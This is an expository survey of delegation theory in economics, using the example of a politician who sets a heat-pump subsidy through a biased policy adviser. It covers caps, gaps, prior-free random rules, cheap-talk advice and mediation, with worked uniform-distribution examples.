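# Delegating a decision to a biased agent who must pay for information

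## The decision, the hidden state and the two parties

In economic theory, delegation means that the person entitled to make a decision lets someone else make it, usually because the other person knows more. Bengt Holmström gave the problem its modern form in 1977, with an expert who has the facts from the start and whose preferences differ somewhat from his superior's. Often, though, nobody has the facts yet, and whoever receives the authority has to gather them. A manager has to find out how well his staff perform, and an official has to commission studies and read them. That person's freedom then affects both how hard he looks and what he does with what he finds. In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, Aghion and Tirole describe the general trade-off, in which a subordinate with more real authority shows more initiative but his superior has less control over the result.

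Ball and Gao (2024), in *Benefiting from Bias*, apply their model of this situation to a politician who relies on a policy adviser. Suppose she has to set a subsidy for households that replace a gas boiler with a heat pump. The right amount depends on how many households would switch at each price, which neither she nor the adviser knows. He could run surveys and study the results of earlier schemes, but this would take him several weeks and might produce nothing usable. He also cares about emissions a little more than she does, so whatever he found, he would want a somewhat larger subsidy than she would.

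Economists call the politician the principal and the adviser the agent. The decision, y, is the size of the subsidy. The state, θ, is the unknown fact on which the best decision depends. It is measured on the same scale as the decision, so θ is the subsidy the politician would choose if she knew how households respond. The adviser's favourite subsidy is θ + β, where β is his bias. Bias here means a difference in aims, so an adviser with a bias of 0.1 can interpret the evidence correctly and still want a subsidy 0.1 larger than she would.

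### Who moves when, and who sees what

In Ball and Gao's model, the politician first announces a delegation set, the list of decisions from which the adviser may choose. The list can contain every number (full discretion), every number up to some ceiling, a few separate options, or only one number, in which case she has in effect made the decision herself. The adviser sees the list and then chooses his effort e, the probability that his research succeeds, at a cost of c(e). If the research succeeds, he learns θ exactly. If it fails, he knows only what both of them knew at the start. Either way, he then picks a decision from the list.

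Ball and Gao assume that the adviser's first bit of effort costs almost nothing and that the cost of each further step towards certainty rises without limit. The adviser therefore does some research whenever knowledge is worth anything to him, but never enough to be sure of learning the state. The politician has to plan for both an adviser who knows the state and one who is guessing.

The politician does not see how hard the adviser worked, whether his research succeeded, or what it showed. Szalay (2005), in *The Economics of Clear Advice and Extreme Options*, calls such information soft, meaning that the adviser has no proof of a finding and could make one up. Ball and Gao adopt Szalay's account of research. Everything else is common knowledge, including the size of the adviser's bias, the cost of effort and the likelihood of each state. The politician can therefore predict how hard he will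 work under any list she might offer.

### The uniform example

Economists often use one special case to get numerical results. The state θ is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1, where 0 is the smallest subsidy that could turn out to be right in the politician's view and 1 is the largest. Her payoff is −(y − θ)², so she loses nothing when the decision y matches the state, and a miss of 0.2 hurts her four times as much as a miss of 0.1. The adviser's payoff is −(y − θ − β)², minus the cost of his effort.

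Ottaviani (2000), in *The Economics of Advice*, works out two benchmarks. If the politician decides alone and knows nothing, her best choice is the middle of the range, y = 1/2. Her expected loss is the average of (1/2 − θ)² over all states, which is the variance of the state, 1/12 (about 0.083). If she gives full discretion to an adviser who already knows the state, he chooses θ + β. The decision misses her ideal by β in every state, so she loses β². Full discretion is therefore better for her when β² is below 1/12, or β is below 1/√12 ≈ 0.289.

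She does better letting an informed adviser choose the subsidy than relying on her own best guess, even if his preferred subsidy is always a quarter of the range above hers. With a bias of 0.1, she loses 0.01 by letting him decide, about an eighth of what she loses by deciding uninformed. A well-placed cap on the subsidy he can choose improves on full discretion.

The figure of 0.289 depends on the principal's belief that all states are equally likely. *Delegation without Priors* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) drops that assumption. Its principal knows only that the state lies between 0 and 1, and she judges each arrangement by the largest loss it could bring her. A fixed decision of 1/2 can miss the state by as much as 1/2, a loss of 1/4, while giving an informed agent discretion never loses her more than β². If she has to settle on one list without randomising, she should leave the choice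 to him whenever β is at most 1/2. Judging by the worst case makes her more willing to delegate, because a fixed decision does worst at the extreme states and she considers only those.

The squared losses mostly keep the algebra short. *Random Cap: Optimal Informationally Robust Delegation* (2026; *Random Cap* below) treats the constant bias as the more serious economic restriction. A single number β cannot describe an adviser who might agree with the politician about small subsidies but disagree with her about large ones.

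### Ignorance, bias and too little research

Now let the adviser start out as ignorant as the politician, and let her give him full discretion. With probability e he learns the state, chooses θ + β and costs her β². With probability 1 − e he learns nothing, chooses his own best guess of 1/2 + β, and costs her 1/12 + β². On average she loses

β² + (1 − e)/12.

The β² is her loss from the biased use of information, and it is the same whether or not the research succeeds. The remainder is her loss from ignorance, which shrinks as he works harder. Ottaviani finds the same split with a different kind of research, in which the adviser always receives a signal. The signal is right with probability t and is otherwise a random draw, and he cannot tell which. The loss there is β² + (1 − t²)/12. Because t is squared, a slight improvement on a worthless signal gains the adviser almost nothing, so he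 may not begin at all.

Some ignorance is unavoidable, since research costs something. But the adviser stops too soon, and the reason lies in his return from learning, Δ, which is his expected gain from knowing the state under the list he has been offered. With full discretion, an adviser who knows the state gets exactly what he wants and loses nothing. One who does not know it loses 1/12 on average. So Δ is 1/12 whatever his bias, and he raises his effort until the cost of a little more effort has climbed to that level:

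c′(e) = Δ = 1/12.

A success is also worth 1/12 to the politician, because it reduces her loss from 1/12 + β² to β². The adviser ignores this gain when choosing his effort, so he bears the whole cost but receives only half the benefit. Maximizing the sum of their payoffs would require him to increase effort until c′(e) reached 1/6. Szalay shows that the adviser's effort falls short even when the two agree on the best decision in every state, so finding an adviser who shares the politician's views does not solve the problem.

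A cost function from Szalay, which Ball and Gao also use, illustrates the sizes involved. It is c(e) = κ[(1 − e) ln(1 − e) + e], where κ measures how costly research is, and the adviser then chooses e = 1 − exp(−Δ/κ). If κ is 1/12, his research succeeds with probability 0.63 under full discretion, whereas the effort that is best for the two parties together would give 0.86. With a bias of 0.1, the politician's expected loss is 0.0407. Of this, 0.0100 comes from the adviser's bias, 0.0113 from ignorance that would remain even at the jointly best effort, and 0.0194, nearly half, from the adviser stopping his research early.

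| Bias β | Politician decides alone | Full discretion, adviser knows the state | Full discretion, adviser pays to learn (κ = 1/12) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.083 | 0.003 | 0.033 |
| 0.10 | 0.083 | 0.010 | 0.041 |
| 0.20 | 0.083 | 0.040 | 0.071 |
| 0.25 | 0.083 | 0.063 | 0.093 |
| 0.30 | 0.083 | 0.090 | 0.121 |

*The politician's expected loss in the uniform example.*

At a bias of 0.25, the politician should delegate the decision to an adviser who already knows the state, but not to one who still has to do the research. In general, full discretion is better than deciding alone when β² is less than e/12. These research costs lower the break-even bias from 0.289 to about 0.23.

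The politician can reduce these losses only through the delegation set, the list of subsidies she allows. This list determines what the adviser does if he is informed, what he does if he is not and, through Δ, how likely he is to be informed. A change that reduces one loss can easily increase another. If she forbids large subsidies, she limits how far he can act on his bias, but she also makes it less useful to him to discover that a large subsidy is called for.

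### Keeping her word

All of this assumes that the politician will stand by the list she announced. That requires commitment, the ability to bind oneself in advance to a rule that one may later regret, and she would regret this one almost every time. If β is 0.1 and the adviser has full discretion, she would like to lower whatever subsidy he picks by 0.1. If he sets it at 0.7, she can infer that he found a state of 0.6, and she would prefer a subsidy of 0.6. If he sets it at 0.6, either he found a state of 0.5 or his research failed and he guessed, and in both cases she would prefer 0.5.

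An agent who expects the principal to discount his figure will ask for more. She will then discount it more heavily, and what was meant as a decision becomes a recommendation for her to interpret. Ottaviani's explanation of why delegation can beat advice starts from this problem. By delegating, the principal commits to accepting decisions she would not make herself once she knew the facts, but those decisions use all of the agent's information.

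Real principals may not be able to bind themselves. Krishna and Morgan (2004), in *Contracting for Information under Imperfect Commitment*, observe that a firm's subunits rarely have absolute authority, since senior managers intervene case by case when it suits them. Szalay limits his model to settings where principals cannot easily go back on a commitment. A legislature cannot rewrite the law for every trial, some company policies are too deeply rooted in the firm's culture to bend, and some principals have a reputation to lose. A statute that fixes the permitted range of subsidies would bind the politician fairly well, but a private assurance to her adviser would hardly bind her.

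A principal who can commit to a rule loses nothing by simply offering the adviser a list of subsidies to choose from. She could instead ask him to report the state and promise a particular subsidy for each possible report. But he would send whichever report led to the subsidy he liked best, so this amounts to letting him choose from a list. The equivalence holds provided that no payment depends on the report and that she does not choose the subsidy at random.

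### Why the adviser gets no bonus

The obvious remedy for an adviser who works too little or leans one way is to pay him more when the facts prove him right. Szalay notes that practice is far from this ideal. Judges' salaries, for example, do not depend on their verdicts. One reason, according to Krishna and Morgan, is that even after the event it may be hard to prove the state to a third party such as a court. A politician who sets the subsidy at 0.6 learns how many households took it up at 0.6, but people can still dispute how many would have done so at 0.4.

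In his main analysis, Szalay assumes the agent is so risk-averse that he values an uncertain payment at the lowest amount it could turn out to be. Such an agent does not respond to bonuses, so the principal pays him a flat wage. This extreme assumption isolates what the principal can achieve by choosing which decisions to permit, without using pay as an incentive. Szalay also notes that his model omits the agent's hopes of promotion, which give him his own reason to decide well. If that reason is strong enough, the principal may not need to strengthen his incentives by limiting his choices.

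Most of the theory makes the same simplification and rules out payments that depend on what the agent does. *Generalized Delegation* (Amador, Bagwell and Carpizo, 2025) treats the absence of such payments as a defining feature of the delegation problem, and lists tariff caps, fiscal rules for governments and the regulation of firms among the problem's applications. *Optimal delegation* (Alonso and Matouschek, 2008) starts from a principal who cannot commit to such payments and instead commits to a set of decisions. The politician's adviser still draws a salary, but it stays the same whichever subsidy he picks and however the scheme turns out.

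## Delegating to an agent who already knows the state

Suppose the adviser already knows the state θ exactly when the politician comes to him, so she only has to decide how much freedom to give him. This is Holmström's original problem, which he returned to in *On The Theory of Delegation* (1984). Ball and Gao point out that whatever subsidy an uninformed adviser would pick, she could impose on an informed one as his only option. Her payoff with an informed adviser is therefore an upper limit on what she can get from one who still has to learn.

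### What a list of permitted decisions can achieve

The politician would most like the subsidy to equal θ in every state, but no list of permitted subsidies achieves this. Any fixed rule without payments is equivalent to a choice from a list, so she has to work out which patterns of decisions a list can produce.

Melumad and Shibano answered this in 1991, and Amador and colleagues restate their result in terms of escalators and stairs. The decision never falls as the state rises. Over some ranges of states the adviser gets his favourite, so the decision climbs with the state, like an escalator. Over others it stays flat, like a stair, because he has reached the edge of a permitted range or is using an isolated option. The decision can also jump from one flat stretch to a higher one, but only at a state where he likes the two options equally. With squared losses, his favourite at that state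 is halfway between them. If she permits 0.4 and 0.6 but nothing in between, an adviser with a bias of 0.1 switches from one to the other at θ = 0.4, where his favourite is 0.5.

### The best cap

A minimum subsidy would not help the politician, because it would matter only in low states, where the adviser already wants a larger subsidy than she does. A cap can help because it restrains him in high states. Let θ̂ be the state at which his favourite subsidy equals the cap, so that the cap is θ̂ + β. He chooses his favourite in states below θ̂ and the cap in states above it.

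Moving the cap a little therefore affects only the states above θ̂, and in all of those the decision is the same number. The politician should set that number as if someone had told her only that the state is at least θ̂. Her best guess would then be the average of the states from θ̂ upwards, which gives

θ̂ + β = E[θ | θ ≥ θ̂].

*The Theory Of Optimal Delegation With An Application To Tariff Caps* (Amador and Bagwell, 2011) describes the same condition as an average bias of zero among the states where the cap binds. The capped decision is too high for the lowest of these states and too low for the highest, but right on average.

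In the uniform example, the average of the states from θ̂ to 1 is (1 + θ̂)/2. Setting this equal to θ̂ + β gives θ̂ = 1 − 2β and a cap of 1 − β. The cap binds with probability 2β. When it does, the state is equally likely to lie anywhere in a range of width 2β centred on the cap, so the politician loses β²/3 on average instead of β². Her total expected loss is

(1 − 2β)β² + 2β(β²/3) = β² − (4/3)β³.

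If the adviser's bias is 0.1, she should allow any subsidy up to 0.9, and he chooses that maximum whenever the state is above 0.8. Her loss is 0.0087, compared with 0.01 under full discretion and 0.083 if she decides alone. The cap reduces her loss only slightly because the adviser still chooses his preferred subsidy in four states out of five.

| Bias β | Best cap | Probability that the cap binds | Loss with the cap | Loss with full discretion |
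|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.0087 | 0.010 |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.0293 | 0.040 |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.0540 | 0.090 |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.0747 | 0.160 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.0833 | 0.250 |

*The politician's expected loss in the uniform example when the adviser knows the state. Deciding alone costs her 0.0833.*

The cap matters more as the bias grows. Full discretion beats deciding alone only up to a bias of 0.289, but delegation with the best cap does so up to 0.5. At a bias of 0.5, the adviser's favourite subsidy is at least 0.5 in every state and the best cap is also 0.5. He therefore always chooses the cap, which is the subsidy she would have picked without him.

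Amador and Bagwell use the theory to explain why members of the World Trade Organization negotiate maximum tariffs instead of exact ones, and why some charge less than their maximum. In the model, a government under heavy pressure from domestic industry sets its tariff at the cap, while one under light pressure sets it lower.

### Why a gap does not pay

The politician could also forbid a middle range of subsidies, hoping to push the adviser towards lower ones. Suppose she removes every subsidy strictly between x − δ and x + δ, and that this gap lies between β and the cap, in the range he would otherwise use. He then moves down to x − δ if his favourite falls in the lower half of the gap, and up to x + δ if it falls in the upper half.

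The agent's favourite decision falls inside the gap with probability 2δ, and he then has to move by a distance equally likely to be anything from 0 to δ. The average squared distance is δ²/3, so his expected loss from the gap is (2/3)δ³.

It hurts the politician by the same amount. If he moves by d, her loss changes from β² to (β + d)², an increase of 2βd + d². The first term is negative when he moves down, towards her favourite, and positive when he moves up. In the uniform example, downward and upward moves are equally likely and equally large, so this term averages to zero. That leaves the average of d², which is again (2/3)δ³. The average subsidy is as biased as before, but the decisions now follow the state less closely.

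When the adviser's bias is 0.1, forbidding subsidies between 0.4 and 0.6 raises the principal's loss from 0.0087 to 0.0093. She might have a reason to accept this larger loss if the adviser still had to learn the state, but she has none when he already knows it.

Holmström proved that in this setting no list of permitted decisions does better than the best interval, meaning an unbroken range. According to Amador and Bagwell, he argued that intervals are common in practice, and his other examples compare only intervals. Much of the later theory is about when restricting the list to an interval is harmless.

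### When a cap stops being the best list

The calculation for the gap also shows where the argument can fail. The upward and downward moves cancelled because all states were equally likely. Let f be the density of the state, which measures how likely the states around each value are, and let f′ be its slope. For a narrow gap, the politician's extra loss is then approximately

(2/3)δ³(f + βf′).

This is positive, so the gap hurts her, as long as f′/f is greater than −1/β. Ball and Gao assume the same inequality to ensure that an interval would be best if the adviser were informed. The density must not fall too quickly as the state rises. When it falls, the lower states in the range affected by the gap are more common than the higher ones, so the adviser lowers his decision more often than he raises it, and his average bias shrinks. If the density falls quickly enough, this gain outweighs the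 loss from decisions that follow the state less closely. With a bias of 0.1, the density may halve over a distance of 0.07, but not over a much shorter one. With a smaller bias, she gains less from pushing his decisions down, so the density can fall even more steeply and the gap will still hurt her.

The inequality has to hold only where the cap leaves the agent free, so an interval is best for many familiar distributions. Martimort and Semenov (2006) gave a condition on the distribution for a constant bias, and Augias and Uhe (2025), in *The Economics of Convex Function Intervals*, link their setting to log-concave densities. These are densities, such as the uniform and the bell curve, whose proportional rate of change f′/f never increases with the state. Once such a density starts to fall faster than the inequality allows, it continues to do so. The average of the states above that point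 is then less than β above it, so the best cap is already binding there. Augias and Uhe also show that in this setting the principal grants more discretion when the agent has better alternatives to taking part.

A cap may not be the best rule when the density falls steeply and then rises again. *Random Cap* gives a simple example with a bias of 0.1, in which the state is either 1/2 or 1 with equal probability. The politician permits only the subsidies 1/2 and 1. In the lower state the adviser would like 0.6, but 1/2 is much closer to this than 1 is, so he picks 1/2. In the higher state he picks 1. She gets her favourite subsidy both times. Her best cap is 1, which lets him take 0.6 in the lower state and gives her an average loss of 0.005. The two options still beat every cap if the distribution is smooth and covers every state from 0 to 1, provided that it is concentrated closely enough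 around 1/2 and 1.

An interval can also fail when the bias changes with the state. Melumad and Shibano studied a uniform state and a bias that changes linearly with it. An interval is best unless the bias is very sensitive to the state, in which case the principal should offer just two decisions. For example, an adviser might agree with the politician when θ is 1/2 but respond only a quarter as strongly as she would to any other finding, so his favourite subsidy is 1/2 + (θ − 1/2)/4. With full discretion he chooses subsidies between 0.375 and 0.625, and she loses 0.047 on average. If she permits only 0.25 and 0.75, this overcautious adviser has to respond more strongly to what he knows. He picks the higher subsidy whenever the state is above 1/2, and her average loss falls to 0.021.

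Alonso and Matouschek found a necessary and sufficient condition for an interval of permitted actions to be optimal when losses are quadratic and the bias can take any form. The condition holds when the two parties' preferences are sufficiently aligned. Amador and Bagwell extended the analysis to more general payoffs. They give sufficient conditions and necessary conditions for an interval to be optimal, and the two sets coincide for a family of preferences that includes quadratic losses.

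Fewer results cover cases where an interval is not best. *Persuasion Meets Delegation* (2019) gives new conditions under which the best list consists of two ranges with a gap between them. Amador and colleagues give conditions for lists of separate options and mixtures of options and ranges. They mention hospitals that ask volunteers to choose among fixed shifts and charities that suggest a few donation amounts.

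### A principal who does not know how likely each state is

All of these conditions assume that the politician knows the distribution of the state. She may not, particularly if nobody has run such a scheme before. *Delegation without Priors* (He and colleagues, November 2026) studies a principal who knows only the range of possible states and judges each rule by its worst case. It merges two papers that two groups wrote independently, one of which was *Prior-Free Delegation* (McGovern, Napp and Zheng, 2026).

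A cap on its own does not help such a principal. Suppose a fixed list contains a subsidy x that the adviser would want in some state. That state is x − β, so he picks x there and she loses β². A fixed list can avoid this loss only by making him choose the same subsidy in every state, or by offering options so extreme that she loses even more. So when the bias is below 1/2, she can do no better with a fixed list than with full discretion.

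The politician can do better by drawing the list at random and then letting the adviser choose from it. He and colleagues illustrate this with a bias of 1/2. With probability 1/3 she imposes a subsidy of 1/4, and with probability 2/3 she lets the adviser choose anything from 1/2 to 1. The fixed subsidy does well in low states and badly in high ones, and the range does the opposite. Her expected loss never exceeds 3/16 (0.1875), whereas with the best fixed list it can reach 0.25.

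The best random rule has the same ingredients. Every list she might draw contains one low subsidy, the default, which equals

a₀ = β(1 − ½e^(1−1/β)).

Most of the lists may also contain a higher range, whose endpoints vary from draw to draw. No list contains anything between the default, a₀, and 2β − a₀. With a bias β of 1/2, this gap runs from 0.408 to 0.592. Her expected loss is at most a₀², or 0.166 in this example.

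The gap follows from how random decisions affect the adviser's incentives. With squared losses, both parties care only about the average decision and its variance, which measures how unpredictable it is. The politician wants the average subsidy to rise with the state but stay below the adviser's favourite. This would tempt him to act as if the state were higher than it is. She cannot fine him, but she can make the higher subsidies riskier, and McGovern and colleagues compare the variance to a payment that both sides lose. Since risk hurts her too, she adds none at the lowest state, where it would deter nobody.

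At θ = 0, then, the decision must be the default for certain. The adviser would like β there, which is slightly above the default, and he would choose a subsidy closer to β if a list offered one. So every list has to exclude the subsidies closer to β than the default is, which are those between a₀ and 2β − a₀. An interval that contains the default and some higher subsidy cannot do this, because it also contains everything in between.

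Under a uniform distribution, this protection would do the politician more harm than good, because the lowest state has zero probability. If she knew the distribution and fixed the bottom of the higher range at 2β − a₀, the adviser would leave the default as soon as the state rose above 0. She would gain only at state 0 and lose in the states just above it. A principal who fears the worst state cannot ignore state 0. The worst distribution for her has point masses at 0 and 1, and between them the density falls at exactly the rate 1/β, the borderline of the earlier condition. The formula for the best cap then holds at every state up to 1 − β, so she is indifferent between a range of caps. Small gaps in this region don't hurt her either.

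How much she gains from the random rule depends on the bias. The width of the gap is βe^(1−1/β), which is 0.18 when the bias is 1/2, 0.012 when it is 1/4 and about 0.00001 when it is 0.1. At a bias of 0.1, the random rule reduces her worst expected loss by about 0.01 per cent. The rule protects her against the worst case, but it does worse than simpler alternatives if the states are in fact equally likely. With a bias of 1/2, her average loss is then 0.146 under the random rule and 0.083 if she chooses 1/2 herself. With a bias of 0.1, it is 0.0098 under the random rule and 0.0087 under the ordinary cap.

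*Random Cap* concedes that lotteries over legal caps are uncommon, but suggests a procedure closer to ordinary budgeting. The politician announces the bottom of the higher range, and the adviser either accepts the default or applies for more. If he applies, a lottery decides whether she approves. The paper compares this to firms that keep investment at a routine level unless a project clears a hurdle, after which much larger sums become available.

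If she knows only the upper limit of the agent's bias, the rule designed for that limit is still the best. McGovern and colleagues add that if she delegates several similar decisions and knows nothing about how their states are related, she should treat each one separately, because linking them gains her nothing.

The gap is more fragile, and disappears if the agent's bias is small in low states and grows quickly enough. He and colleagues give the example of an agent whose favourite decision is 0.1 + 1.5θ. The principal can accept his choices at the bottom of the range, so there is no default to protect, and she randomises only the cap. The gap also disappears when the bias is constant but she knows the average state and that average exceeds β. *Random Cap* shows that her best rule is then to draw a cap at random and allow every decision below it. She no longer has to guard against a distribution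 concentrated on the lowest states, because it would contradict the average she knows.

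## Asking for advice instead of handing over the decision

All of these rules, random or fixed, depend on the politician keeping her word. Suppose she cannot commit to a rule. The adviser still knows the state at no cost, but he can only send her a message, and she then sets whatever subsidy she thinks best. The message costs him nothing, she cannot check it, and it binds neither of them. Economists call this cheap talk. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, worked out how much a biased expert can convey this way.

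### Why she cannot believe an exact figure

If the adviser reports an exact figure, the politician will discount it and he will inflate it to compensate, just as when she can overrule his decisions. Whatever she deducts, he does best by adding that much plus β, so the discounting and inflating never settle.

The adviser can still be truthful if his statements are vaguer. Suppose his bias is 0.1 and both understand that he will only tell her whether the state is above or below 0.3. She sets the subsidy at the average state in each case, which is 0.15 if he says "below" and 0.65 if he says "above". If the state is 0.2, the adviser would like a subsidy of 0.3. He would exaggerate slightly if he could, but saying "above" would make the subsidy 0.35 too high for him. Saying "below" makes it only 0.15 too low, so he tells the truth.

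### How the messages divide up the states

An equilibrium is a pair of strategies in which each party does as well as possible given what the other does. Crawford and Sobel proved that in every equilibrium, the adviser's messages sort the states into a limited number of intervals, and the politician learns only which interval contains the state. Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)*, found mistakes in the original proof that such equilibria exist, but the theorem is correct and they supplied a sound proof.

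Wolitzky (2024) presents the argument for intervals in *Lecture 4* of an MIT course. It starts from any two subsidies that the politician might choose after hearing from the adviser. The adviser prefers whichever is closer to his favourite, so he likes them equally in one state, t, where his favourite, t + β, lies halfway between them. In lower states he steers the politician to the lower subsidy, and in higher states to the higher one.

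When she hears a message that leads to the lower subsidy, she can therefore infer that the state is at most t, and she will not set a subsidy above t. Since the halfway point between the two subsidies is t + β, the higher one must be at least t + 2β. Any two subsidies she might choose are thus at least 2β apart, and only a limited number fit between 0 and 1.

The adviser's indifference at each boundary also fixes where the intervals lie. In the uniform example, the politician responds to each message with the midpoint of its interval. Let one interval run from s to t and the next from t to u. In state t the adviser's favourite, t + β, must be equally far from the two midpoints, which gives

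u − t = (t − s) + 4β.

Each interval is 4β wider than the one below it. Because the adviser is biased upwards, the higher subsidy has to be further from the boundary than the lower one, or he would claim a higher state than the true one. His messages are therefore least precise when the state is high.

If there are N intervals and the lowest has width w, their widths add up to Nw + 2N(N − 1)β, which must equal 1. Since w has to be positive, the largest possible number of intervals is the largest N for which

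2N(N − 1)β < 1.

With a bias of 0.1, the left side is 0.4 for two intervals and 1.2 for three, so the adviser can convey only two messages. The intervals are 0.3 and 0.7 wide, which gives the boundary of 0.3 and the subsidies of 0.15 and 0.65 used above. In general, the politician's expected loss is

1/(12N²) + β²(N² − 1)/3.

The first term is what she would lose if the N intervals were equally wide, and the second is the extra loss from their unequal widths. The adviser knows the state exactly, but with a bias of 0.1 she learns only whether it is above 0.3. Her total loss is still only 0.0308, well below the 0.0833 she loses by deciding alone.

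An equilibrium with two intervals requires a bias below 1/4. At 1/4 or above, the only equilibrium is what economists call babbling, in which the adviser's message conveys nothing. Babbling is also an equilibrium at smaller biases. If the decision-maker ignores the adviser, he has no reason to make his message informative, and she is right to ignore an uninformative message. With a bias of 0.05, the adviser can convey three messages, but equilibria with two messages and with one also exist.

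Before the adviser learns the state, he and the politician both prefer the equilibrium with the most detailed advice. She always sets the subsidy at the average state given what she has heard, so his bias never raises the subsidy on average, and his expected loss exceeds hers by exactly β² in every equilibrium.

Chen, Kartik and Sobel (2008), in *Selecting Cheap-Talk Equilibria*, give a further reason to expect it. They look for equilibria in which an adviser in the lowest state would not want to reveal that state, even if he could prove it. With a bias of 0.1, he wants a subsidy of 0.1 in that state, and proving the state would get him 0. Under babbling he gets 0.5, so he would reveal the state, since 0 is closer to what he wants. With two messages he gets 0.15, which is closer to 0.1 than 0 is, so he would not.

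### Why full discretion loses less

With an adviser whose bias is 0.1, the politician's loss is 0.0308 if she asks for his advice and 0.0100 if she gives him full discretion. In *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, Dessein (2000) examined when a principal should give up control so that an organisation makes better use of what its members know. In the version published in 2002, he showed that the principal does better to hand over the decision if interests are close enough for advice to influence her at all.

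The formula above proves this for the uniform example. Advice can influence her only if N is at least 2, which makes N² − 1 at least 3. The second term is then at least β², which is her entire loss under full discretion, and the first term adds to it. With two messages, her loss under advice is exactly 1/48 (about 0.021) larger than under full discretion.

Under full discretion, the subsidy is too high by the same small amount in every state. Under advice it is right on average, but the agent's messages are credible only if they cover wider and wider intervals of states, and the principal has to guess where the state lies within each one. When the bias β is small, her loss from advice is about β/3, while her loss from full discretion is proportional to β². Even at a bias of 0.01, when the two almost agree, the agent can convey only seven messages, and the highest covers more than a quarter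 of all states. She loses 0.0033 by taking his advice and 0.0001 by letting him choose.

Dessein also found that the politician can sometimes do better by giving the decision to an intermediary than by giving it to the adviser. The intermediary is a colleague whose bias lies between hers and the adviser's, and who asks the adviser before deciding. If the adviser's bias is 0.2 and the colleague's is 0.17, the two differ by only 0.03, so the adviser can send the colleague one of four distinct messages. The politician's loss is then 0.0386, slightly less than the 0.0400 she would lose if she gave the adviser full discretion. If the adviser's bias is 0.1, no intermediary helps her, because the lost detail hurts her more than the smaller bias helps.

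### When she should keep the decision

Foerster and Habermacher describe Dessein's trade-off as one between losing information and losing control, and note that a principal whose aims differ considerably from the agent's may prefer to keep authority and accept noisy advice. This never happens in the uniform example, because the agent's messages already carry no information at a bias of 0.25, while full discretion beats deciding alone up to a bias of 0.289.

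The size of the bias matters only relative to her uncertainty. Suppose earlier schemes had narrowed the right subsidy to a range 0.3 wide. Her loss from deciding alone would then be 0.0075, which is less than the 0.0100 she would lose by giving full discretion to an adviser with a bias of 0.1.

Informative advice can also beat full discretion when the possible states are discrete. Wolitzky uses an example with four states, 0, 1/4, 1/2 and 3/4. With a bias of 0.1, an adviser in state 1/4 would like a subsidy of 0.35. An honest report gets him 0.25 and the smallest possible lie gets him 0.5, so he is honest. She learns the state exactly and loses nothing, while she would lose 0.01 under full discretion. He is honest because the gaps between states prevent him from exaggerating slightly, and he would no longer be honest with a bias of 3/16 or a much finer grid of states.

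When the state has a smooth distribution, whether advice beats delegation depends on the distribution's shape. Deimen and Szalay (2024), in *Communication in the Shadow of Catastrophe*, cite Chen and Gordon (2015), who study the Beta family of distributions and find conditions on the bias and the variance under which advice is informative and also beats delegation. Deimen and Szalay's own model has a different kind of disagreement, which depends on the state. The expert wants the response that fits the state, but the decision-maker also incurs a loss from every departure from the existing plan, so she responds less than he would like. They agree when the state is at its expected value and disagree more the further it lies from that value.

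Deimen and Szalay use the Deepwater Horizon blowout of 2010 as an example. BP had budgeted time and money for a drilling plan and kept to it when experts suggested significant changes. In their model, stretching the whole distribution of states makes advice and delegation worse in the same proportion, so it never changes which is better. Making extreme states more likely while holding the variance fixed harms only advice, because the decision-maker responds too little to advice in extreme states. The case for keeping the decision is therefore stronger when the states follow a bell curve than when their distribution has heavier tails.

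Delegation also loses its advantage when there are only two options. Suppose the law allows only a subsidy of 0.25 or 0.75. With a bias of 0.1, an adviser with full discretion picks the higher one whenever the state is above 0.4. Now suppose the politician keeps the decision and he recommends a subsidy by the same rule. She infers that the state averages 0.7 when he recommends the higher one and 0.2 when he recommends the lower one, and she follows his advice in either case. The outcome is the same under both arrangements because his recommendation only has to identify one of two options.

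### Adding a mediator or a second round of talk

A politician who cannot commit to a delegation set can still do better than with a single message from the adviser. *Mediation, arbitration and negotiation* (Goltsman, Hörner and colleagues, 2009) studies this in the uniform example, using a neutral mediator who hears the adviser's report in private and recommends a subsidy, which the politician is free to ignore. The mediator has to add noise to be useful, because passing on the report in full or in part achieves nothing that the adviser could not have done himself.

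For a bias of 0.1, under one of the best rules, the mediator recommends 0.1 if the state is below 0.04, 0.18 if it is between 0.04 and 0.32, and 0.66 if it is higher. But with probability 1/126, he ignores the report and recommends 0.1 whatever the state is. Without this noise, the politician would take a recommendation of 0.1 to mean that the state was between 0 and 0.04, and she would set the subsidy at 0.02. An adviser who saw a state in that range would find this too low and would exaggerate. With the noise, a recommendation of 0.1 occasionally comes from a much higher state, so 0.1 is exactly her best guess. The adviser is then willing to reveal that the state is in the lowest range, which allows three distinct messages instead of two.

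Her loss falls from 0.0308 to 0.0300. Goltsman and colleagues prove that no mediator can bring it below β(1 − β)/3 and that this mediator reaches that limit.

Noise can come from a faulty channel instead of a person. Blume, Board and Kawamura (2007), in *Noisy talk*, show that if messages sometimes go astray and the politician cannot tell when, a suitable error rate achieves the same limit. They trace the idea to an example by Roger Myerson, in which a carrier pigeon that arrives only half the time allows communication that a reliable messenger would not.

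Two rounds of conversation can replace the mediator. Krishna and Morgan describe the method in a different 2004 paper from the one on contracts. With a bias of 0.1 again, the adviser first tells the politician whether the state is above 0.2. If it is not, she sets the subsidy at 0.1. If it is, they draw a lottery that neither can rig. For example, each could name a number from 1 to 9 at the same moment, and the remainder after dividing the sum by 9 would decide the result. With probability 4/9 the conversation ends and she sets 0.6. Otherwise he also tells her whether the state is above 0.4, and she sets 0.3 if it is not or 0.7 if it is.

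The lottery keeps the agent honest in the first round. In state 0.15 he would like 0.25, and he would claim a state above 0.2 if he could be sure of getting 0.3, but the risk of getting 0.6 deters him. The politician's loss is again 0.0300.

Conversation can match the best mediator only up to a bias of 1/8. To do so, it must give the adviser his favourite subsidy, β, in state 0, and Goltsman and colleagues show that she must then choose β in every state up to 2β. In state 2β he wants 3β, so he gets 2β less than he would like. If he claims a higher state, the worst she can do to him is set the subsidy at the average of all the higher states, (1 + 2β)/2. Once the bias exceeds 1/8, that subsidy is less than 2β above his favourite, so he makes the claim. No finite number of rounds can then equal the mediator, although Krishna and Morgan found informative conversations for biases up to about 0.354,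 well beyond the point where a single message becomes uninformative.

| Bias β | One message | Best mediator | Full discretion | Best cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
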